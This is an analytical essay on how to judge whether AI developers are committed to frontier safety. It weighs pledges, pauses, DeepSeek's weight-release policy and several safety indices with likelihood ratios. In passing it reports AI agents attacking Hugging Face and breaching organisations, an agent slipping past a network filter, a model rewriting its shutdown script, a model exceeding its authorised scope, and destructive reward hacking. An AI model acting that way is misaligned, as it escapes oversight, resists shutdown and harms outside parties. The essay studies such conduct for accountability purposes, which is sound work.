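With invented values of $t = 0.1$, $k_c = 0.9$ and $k_u = 0.2$, the ratio is 1.08, and a 25% probability of commitment rises only to 26%. If the assessor knows that an event tested the promise and the developer kept it, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 60%. If the developer broke it, the ratio is 0.125 and the probability falls to 4%.

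Outsiders learn the most from seeing how a developer acts when keeping a promise puts it at a disadvantage, but they have very few cases to study. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and no model put its provisions for the Critical level to the test until Astra in the summer of 2026. Companies can also avoid a test by setting a threshold very high, or by rewriting the promise before a model reaches the threshold.

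| Promise made | Developer | Promise | What tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had secured, over four years, for controlling superintelligent AI | The team's requests for chips | The team reportedly got far less |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Stronger models and faster rivals | Anthropic made the pause conditional in February 2026 |
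| May 2024 | Meta | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The deadline | Meta met it |
| May 2024 | xAI | The same | The deadline | xAI issued a draft on time and a final version in August |
| May 2024 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | The same | The deadline | Zhipu AI missed it |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | Test models for safety before release | The release of V3.2 in December 2025 | DeepSeek published no tests |
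| December 2026 | DeepSeek | Withhold the most capable models from download unless there is a margin of safety | The first model that reaches the frontier in a risk area | No test yet |

### Computing power and staff

In 2023 OpenAI made the unusual move of pledging a specific share of a scarce resource. It promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

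This was a good test because OpenAI could also use the same chips to train new models or serve paying customers. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI in late 2026, which has different safety staff and different problems.

The wording also made the promise hard to check. If a company had 100 units of computing capacity when it made such a pledge, and its capacity then tripled every year, it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over four years, or 4,000 in total. If the pledge meant a fifth of the original capacity in every year, the safety team would get 80 units, which is 2% of the total. If it meant a fifth of one year's original capacity spread over the four years, the team would get 20 units, or 0.5%. A casual reader would probably have expected 800 units, so the company could keep its promise on the narrowest reading while providing a fortieth of what that reader expected.

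A new department can be just as hard to interpret. ByteDance reportedly created one for data and safety in August 2026, but reports mostly describe work on the supply and quality of data, which any developer needs to build a better model. Before treating the department as evidence of commitment to frontier safety, an assessor would want to know how many of its staff work on severe risks and whether any of them can delay a release.

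### What the Seoul and Chinese pledges produced

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

Outsiders can easily check the first part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Eight of the twenty signatories are missing, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu AI. Some of them may have published a framework after METR compiled the list, so an assessor should check each company's website before recording a broken promise. The list is consistent with the earlier finding that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

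Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's framework as following from its Seoul commitment. xAI took longer. It issued a draft in February 2025, said it would revise it within three months and finished in August. The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), concentrates on malicious use and attempts to get round safeguards, and gives less attention to loss of control.

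Publishing a framework takes a few employees some weeks, so missing the deadline is stronger evidence about a developer's commitment than meeting it. If 95% of committed developers and 70% of uncommitted ones would publish on time, the likelihood ratio for commitment is about 1.4 when a developer meets the deadline and one sixth when it misses. The ratio for a missed deadline should be closer to 1 if the company's government discourages disclosure.

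After Mistral received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, it told Axios that the Index penalised open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This defence has some merit, but Mistral was already releasing open-weight models when it signed the Seoul commitments, and customers who want to misuse a model won't add controls.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments, which included safety testing before release. Chinese models were improving quickly at the time, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

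DeepSeek released V3.2 a year later. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model's system card did not mention any pre-deployment safety evaluations. Transformer accepted that DeepSeek might have run some without publishing the results, and the unnamed source in the South China Morning Post had said that the company did test for frontier risks. It is therefore fairest to record the promise as "unverified" rather than "broken". But if a company publishes nothing about its tests, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped testing, so its promise to test puts little pressure on it.

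### Two readings of a weakened promise

The second part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to stop, has been harder to keep in written policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

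OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also included Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios noted that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that its panel shares those concerns, so the reviewers may have favoured a harsher interpretation.

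The harsher reading is that the companies retreated. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, mostly because rivals carry on. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have written the exception then. Instead, customers, recruits and regulators gave it credit for an unconditional promise for more than two years, and it removed the promise as its models became more powerful and valuable. This sequence fits well with Rosenstock's warning that companies can learn to send signals without acting on them.

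On the other reading, Anthropic corrected a mistake. If one careful company stops while the rest continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from less careful companies. The company that stopped would also have less money for safety research and less influence over its industry. It would have been worse for Anthropic to keep the old text and quietly ignore it later. Some companies might also be sincerely willing to stop if the others did, and a conditional promise expresses that accurately.

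Promises that depend on rivals are fragile because one careless developer is enough to release all the others. A company might promise to hold back only if all eight of its main rivals do. If each rival has a 90% chance of holding back and they decide independently, all eight will do so only 43% of the time.

Other conduct can help an assessor choose between the readings. A company that was only adjusting to its rivals would keep the safeguards that don't depend on what rivals do, and would want rules that bound everyone. Anthropic looks better by this standard than it does from the change to its text alone. It published a detailed Risk Report in August and kept its expanded biological safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reported its chief executive's call for guardrails, which OpenAI echoed. Still, the condition gives Anthropic a great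 deal of discretion, because the company decides for itself whether it has a "significant" lead.

Weakening a promise under competition should lower an assessor's estimate of a developer's commitment only slightly, because committed developers also have reasons to do it. If 50% of committed developers and 70% of uncommitted ones would do it, a 25% probability of commitment falls to 19%.

### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

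OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work several times in the second half of the year. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

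Both companies had just had serious accidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

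A sceptic can say these companies had to pause. If a developer's agents have broken into another company's systems, running them unchanged risks lawsuits, new regulation and another break-in. Engineers also have to stop a faulty training run to repair it, whatever they think about severe risks. A pause after an accident is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than a pause without one. If 90% of committed developers and 60% of uncommitted ones would pause after an accident, the pause has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 25% probability of commitment to 33%. If 30% of committed developers and 5% of uncommitted ones would pause without an accident, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 25% to 67%.

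But an uncommitted company could also have patched the hole and carried on, so the pause is evidence of commitment only to the extent that it went beyond the repair. OpenAI's September pause covered its most capable models in general, although the incident that triggered it involved one agent in one run. That breadth is a fairly good sign. The timing is less encouraging, because the incident came only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI had either made its August pause too short or used it to work on the wrong safeguards, which can happen even when a company is willing to stop.

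OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. In late September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this before launch, so OpenAI could have released the model anyway. But it also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra in the meantime.

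OpenAI confirmed in a post of 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It had also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay.

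If that is right, the delay is the rarer and more informative kind of pause. But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the motive. Late chips or unfinished data could also delay a training run, and any company would prefer to attribute such a delay to caution. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If training starts then and Anthropic explains which safeguards improved, its account will be easier to believe.

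Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to limit how fast AI can improve itself. If such a model arrived every three months, the rule would apply about 15% of the time. Anthropic would give up less than 15% of its research progress, because its researchers could keep using the previous model and would lose only what the new one would have added. Outsiders can't see which model an Anthropic researcher is using, so they can't check this promise without some kind of inspection.

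So in November Anthropic did roughly what it had stopped promising to do in February. An assessor who scored only the text of its policy would have given the company a lower score and missed the more important evidence. But the delay doesn't settle the argument about the text, because the revised policy allows Anthropic to pause when its competitive position permits, and a harder test would come if it were behind its competitors.

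Chinese developers have shown restraint in what they release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot curbed offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. Moonshot may lose some customers among security professionals because of its curb. The financial effect of Z.ai's staged release is harder to estimate. Waiting to release a model's parameters brings less attention and fewer early users, but it could increase Z.ai's income if people can meanwhile use the model only through the company's own service.

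Several companies adopted similar limits within a few months, so they may not have acted independently. They may have been responding to the same American accidents or had the same regulator in mind. Actualno mentions a Chinese standards committee's new framework, published in September, which warned for the first time that powerful models could evade safeguards and resist shutdown. If official pressure prompted all these limits, each one is weaker evidence about the company that adopted it.

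### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. Liu notes that DeepSeek treats a model's tendencies separately from its abilities, since a model that can deceive people won't necessarily try to.

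DeepSeek distributes its models through its own website and programming interface (the hosted service) and as open weights for public download. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company will now approve downloads separately from the hosted service, because the service's filters don't protect a downloaded copy.

For each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns one of three levels.

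| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without the service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
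| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A documented margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines, and approval by the committee |

A model can be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks. The classification doesn't use an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model that is mediocre on average may still be the best available tool for breaking into a network. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay the model, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

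DeepSeek will test, with its service's filters turned off, every model it considers releasing for download. This matters because testing only the filtered service can miss much of a model's unsafe behavior. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Concordia AI, an outside organization, had found the week before that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

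An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees DeepSeek's AI risk management policy. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may also invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who release it. This separation is valuable, but the committee that makes the decision can still include product managers, who usually want models to come out on time.

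The main weakness is that all three levels depend on what other companies have released. Let $c$ be a new model's ability in some risk area, $o$ that of the strongest open-weight model and $f$ that of the leading closed one. Then

$$\text{L1 if } c < o, \qquad \text{L2 if } o \le c < f, \qquad \text{L3 if } c \ge f$$

If $c$ is 60, $o$ is 55 and $f$ is 75, the model is L2. If a less careful rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, where the lightest conditions apply, even though it is as dangerous as before.

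A reasonable argument for this is that someone planning an attack could already download the rival's better model, so DeepSeek's release would add little. The argument is weaker if DeepSeek's model is cheaper to run or easier to modify. It is also weak if every developer adopts it, because the strongest open-weight release would then set the standard for all. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to be absolute, but they apply in full only at L2 and L3. They also have no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement.

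DeepSeek says its future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. It hasn't promised to release its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, so readers won't be able to tell whether that margin is wide or narrow.

### What would test the policy

The policy qualifies what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors a few months earlier. He said the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Changing that plan for safety reasons looks like a sacrifice, since openness made DeepSeek famous.

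Withholding a model's weights may be a profitable sacrifice, however. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Its income from businesses must come from its hosted service, which by DeepSeek's own analysis earned about $562,000 on an average day in early 2025 from R1 alone. If DeepSeek sells access to its best model without releasing the weights, some companies that would have run it for free will have to pay. Others, especially those that can't send confidential data to an outside server, will switch to open-weight models from Alibaba or Moonshot. An uncommitted developer could easily decide that it would gain more from the first group than it would lose from the second, and give safety as its reason for withholding the weights.

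Withholding only the weights would be ambiguous evidence of DeepSeek's commitment to safety, because a company could also use safety as an excuse to close its models. Delaying the hosted service as well would be stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would then lose money whichever customers it had in mind. Releasing the weights after a documented delay would also be evidence of commitment if DeepSeek had reduced the model's dangerous abilities and outside tests confirmed the reduction. A company using safety as an excuse would have no reason to open its models again.

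The first real chance to check DeepSeek's policy may come soon, with the successor to V4.1-Flash. The policy applies to unreleased models, so it came too late for V4.1-Flash, which anyone can already download. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash beat every rival in its comparison on CyberGym, the cybersecurity benchmark. If that comparison included the leading closed models and the benchmark is a fair guide to ability in cyberattacks, a new model with the same score would be L3 in that area. An assessor can compare any level DeepSeek discloses for the successor in each area with what CAISI or Concordia AI finds. If DeepSeek gave an L1 rating to a model that outsiders place at the frontier, it would come close to breaking its promise.

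Liu doubts that companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Transformer's complaint about V3.2 suggests an easier test to start with. DeepSeek has promised to include a statement on risks in its future model cards, and anyone can check whether the next card has one.

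## Combining the evidence into one judgement

The evidence about a developer often conflicts. DeepSeek, for example, has published no qualifying safety papers and did badly in outside tests of its safeguards, but it now has a policy that could stop it from releasing its most capable models for download. An assessor can deal with such conflicts by grading a developer in several areas and averaging the grades, or by estimating how much each finding should change the probability that the developer is committed. The AI Safety Index is the most complete attempt at grading.

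### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

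| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
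| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Only some of these domains concern frontier safety. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company ran on its current models, Safety Frameworks covers its written policies, and Existential Safety covers its strategy and research for controlling very advanced AI. Current Harms combines safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use. Governance and Accountability mostly covers corporate structure and whistleblower protection. Information Sharing includes published specifications, voluntary agreements and the company's stance on regulation.

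The reviewers had no fixed weights within a domain, so two of them could agree on every fact and still give different grades. They also applied indicators unevenly at times. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D.

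The six domains count equally, though they contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer also weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1.7%. Dangerous-capability evaluations get 2.8% and watermarks get 1.9%. Someone assessing commitment to frontier safety would want the evaluations to count for much more than watermarks.

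Some indicators also barely distinguish between companies. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark is one of the nine indicators in Current Harms, and Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) reports that leading models' scores cluster between 0.90 and 0.98.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

One way to test the ranking is to keep only the three domains closest to frontier safety (Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety). The Institute publishes domain results only as letter grades, so an outsider has to convert them back to numbers. On the Institute's scale, a B- is 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

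| Company | Published score | Average of all six letter grades | Average of the three frontier domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.77 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

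The top four companies keep their order, though Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to 0.13. xAI moves from seventh place to fifth, above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Most of xAI's rise comes from dropping Current Harms. xAI got an F in that domain, while both Chinese companies got a C-. The F was partly due to reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of children. xAI already overtakes Z.ai on letter grades once the weight of Current Harms falls from a sixth to about a tenth, if the other five domains share the rest equally.

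A regulator could reasonably give those images a lot of weight. They matter less for judging work on cyberattacks or loss of control, although a company that fails to prevent such obvious misuse may also be careless about other kinds.

xAI's fifth place owes a lot to its having published a safety framework, which neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud had done. But the company hasn't always acted on the document. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which came out a month after the model, no longer included them. An assessor who cares about conduct might therefore put xAI back below the two Chinese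 companies.

Letter grades only approximate the published scores, because each letter covers a range. Alibaba Cloud, for example, is ahead of Z.ai on the letter grades but 0.01 behind it on the published scores. For all nine companies, the average of the six letters is lower than the published score, which suggests that the Institute rounds domain grades down. If it does, an F could stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI's true average in the three frontier domains would then lie between 0.57 and 1.0, and Z.ai's between 0.23 and 0.8. xAI is probably ahead of Z.ai on those domains, but this isn't certain because the ranges overlap.

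The Institute itself seems unsure where a grade begins. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Evidence that never reached the reviewers

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had to rely on public material for them. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies tell it, so it assumes their official reports are truthful. The Index may therefore underrate a company that does good work but publishes little about it, and overrate one that makes mediocre work sound better than it is.

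Answering the survey is one of the indicators in Information Sharing. A company that ignores it loses credit on that indicator and may lose more because the reviewers lack the information it would have given. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the growing number of responses showed that companies care. But they may care mostly about their grades, since filling in a survey takes little more than a few employees' time.

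The cut-off date is a bigger problem for anyone using the grades in December 2026. The reviewers graded the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training, and before DeepSeek published its release policy. Some of these events are among the best evidence of how developers act when safety requires them to give something up.

### What the other indices measure

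Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, addresses frontier safety more directly. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer, scores seven companies on each, and weights the actions by how important he thinks they are. On planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, for instance, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. But the weights are one person's judgement, and he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

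SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. Any company could raise its score to 51% by copying the best provision its peers had adopted on each criterion.

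SaferAI's ratings depend on what a document promises. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and did not check whether the promised processes were any good. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because its framework was more explicit about how models could cause harm. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because Google DeepMind had done more safety research.

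SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason for caution about G42's rank. Their score for Anthropic is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the weaker promise to pause that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

A company can disclose a lot about how it builds a model without doing much to reduce severe risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, including water use, the sources of training data and terms of use. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. DeepSeek was in the middle group with Anthropic and OpenAI, although the AI Safety Index puts it far below them.

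One transparency indicator covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model. This information would be very useful for judging commitment, but companies are particularly secretive about computing power, so the indicator mostly shows what outsiders don't know.

| Index | What it measures | Companies | Who sets the weights | Main limit for judging commitment |
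|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Safety practice, harms, governance and disclosure | 9 | Each reviewer within a domain; domains count equally | Mixes frontier safety with other subjects |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions to make advanced AI safer | 7 | Its author | Not maintained since September 2025 |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | Written promises on risk management | 12 | Its researchers | Ignores whether companies keep the promises |
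| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure | 13 | One point for each indicator | Mostly about subjects other than severe risks |

None of these indices estimates the probability that a company is committed, so an assessor who wants that estimate has to go back to the individual findings.

### A worked assessment of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful case because the evidence about it is mixed. As in the earlier examples, the assessor starts with a 25% probability that the company is committed, which is odds of 1 to 3. Nobody has measured how often committed and uncommitted developers would produce each finding, so the percentages in this table are illustrative guesses.

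| Finding | If committed | If not committed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualifying safety papers by May 2026 | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| No published dangerous-capability tests | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| No safety heading in the long V4 report | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| A separate safety reward in R1's training | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Weak safeguards in outside tests without filters | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
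| An unnamed source's claim that DeepSeek tests for frontier risks | 56% | 32% | 1.75 |
| A published account of its agents' destructive reward hacking | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| The December 2026 policy on releasing weights | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

DeepSeek is so open about other subjects that the missing papers, tests and heading count against it. The safety reward carries almost no weight. The figures for outside tests and the unnamed source come from the earlier examples.

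The release policy gets only a modest likelihood ratio because no model has yet tested it and the developer could profit from withholding weights. The account of reward hacking is unflattering, but it also helps other engineers, and publishing it requires little sacrifice.

If the findings are independent, the assessor can simply multiply:

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.56^3 \times 1.06 \times 0.57 \times 1.75 \times 1.5^2 \approx 0.14$$

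Odds of 0.14 to 1 are a probability of about 12%, so the evidence has cut the starting figure roughly in half.

But the findings are not independent. DeepSeek's managers may have a general rule against publishing on safety, perhaps for political reasons, and one such rule would explain the missing papers, the missing tests and the missing heading. Suppose that 30% of developers of either kind have this rule and that it always produces all three silences. To keep the totals in the table at 50% and 90%, each silence must then occur in two-sevenths of committed developers without the rule and six-sevenths of uncommitted ones. If the silences are independent among those developers, the ratio for all three together is

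$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times (2/7)^3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times (6/7)^3} = \frac{0.316}{0.741} \approx 0.43$$

Multiplying the three ratios separately gives 0.17, which is far stronger evidence against DeepSeek. The first silence provided most of the information. A fourth silence with the same percentages, such as not answering the Institute's survey, would raise the combined ratio to 0.45. A rule against publishing would produce complete silence, so each further gap makes the rule a more likely explanation.

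The same correction applies to evidence in DeepSeek's favour. It may have published the account of reward hacking and the release policy because officials or customers had started asking about severe risks. If the chance of such pressure is 30% regardless of the company's commitment, and the pressure always produces both documents, the documents' combined ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.36.

The two corrections raise the overall ratio from 0.41 to 0.62 and the probability of commitment from 12% to 17%. Allowing for common causes removes about half the weight of the evidence, because much of it was the same evidence counted more than once.

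A single figure of 17% is still too precise. Another assessor could reasonably start anywhere from 15% to 40%, and put the chance of a rule against publishing at 10% to 50%. Combining these ranges gives results from 6% to 39%, and changing the other ratios would widen that range. DeepSeek is therefore probably not committed to frontier safety, but the evidence is too thin to be confident.

Several facts could move the estimate a long way:

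- DeepSeek could publish an unflattering dangerous-capability result before launching its next model. With the earlier ratio of 6 for such a result, the probability would rise from 17% to about 55%.
- It could delay its hosted service for safety reasons without an accident to force its hand. The earlier examples also gave this kind of pause a ratio of 6.
- It could break its new policy, for instance by releasing a model's weights without the tests it has promised. A broken promise had a ratio of 0.125, which would reduce the probability to below 3%.
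- Someone could establish how many of its staff work on severe risks and how much computing power they get. This would be better than any of the indirect evidence, because it would measure the commitment itself.

A probability has a clear meaning: if an assessor gives many developers a 17% chance of being committed, about one in six of them should turn out to be. That is at least a partial answer to the objection that the exercise gives guesses a false air of science. A reader made a similar complaint in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, calling it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asking what a score of 50% would mean.

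The final figure is only as good as the guesses behind it. The main benefit of writing the guesses down is that two people who disagree about DeepSeek can find out why. One may think an uncommitted company would never have written the December policy, while the other thinks the policy is good marketing. They can then look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about whether the company deserves an F.

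### Common errors

Someone who consults several indices can easily count the same evidence twice without noticing. The AI Safety Index takes the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and also uses SaferAI's evidence. Its indicator for technical safety research extends the list from AI Lab Watch. If all three sources rate Anthropic highly, they may be relying on the same policy and the same papers. A fact can also count twice within one index. In the AI Safety Index, a published framework helps a company in Safety Frameworks and again in Information Sharing, which has an indicator for keeping the Seoul commitments. Tracing every grade back to the underlying facts and counting each fact once avoids both problems.

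Scoring missing evidence as zero is another mistake. In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three still got an F. An assessor can instead mark a domain as unknown and calculate a range. DeepSeek's six letter grades average 0.23. If its unpublished work in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability would have earned the D+ that Meta got in each, the average would be 0.67. xAI's letter-grade average of 0.45 falls within that range, so an assessor can't tell from the published evidence which company has better practices.

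This generosity shouldn't extend to a missing safety framework. A framework is supposed to be a public document that outsiders can hold a company to, so a company that hadn't published one by June 2026 deserved its low grade in that domain.

The third error is to treat a snapshot as part of a trend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the two later editions give these overall scores:

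| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

DeepSeek's winter score looks unusual when all three columns are compared, whereas the last two alone would suggest that its safety work had collapsed. The winter edition credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks and the company with helping to set standards, but the next edition listed no progress. The panel also changed, from six reviewers to eight and then seven. The indicators have changed too since the first edition in 2024, which had 42, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

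Meta's rise and xAI's fall, the two changes that the Future of Life Institute emphasised in 2026, are harder to interpret because of who answered its survey. xAI responded only for the winter edition and Meta only for the summer one. Going by the letter grades, about three-quarters of xAI's fall came from two domains, Governance and Accountability and Information Sharing. Nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which is part of Governance and Accountability, and responding to the survey counts towards Information Sharing. xAI may well have become less careful, but part of its lower score probably reflects the missing survey response.

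The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, but the researchers had also added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's official page. A company could therefore have disclosed as much as before and received a lower score.

An assessor can find a real trend by following one fact that both editions recorded in the same way. For example, Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The company became less open about those subjects, even though its total score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

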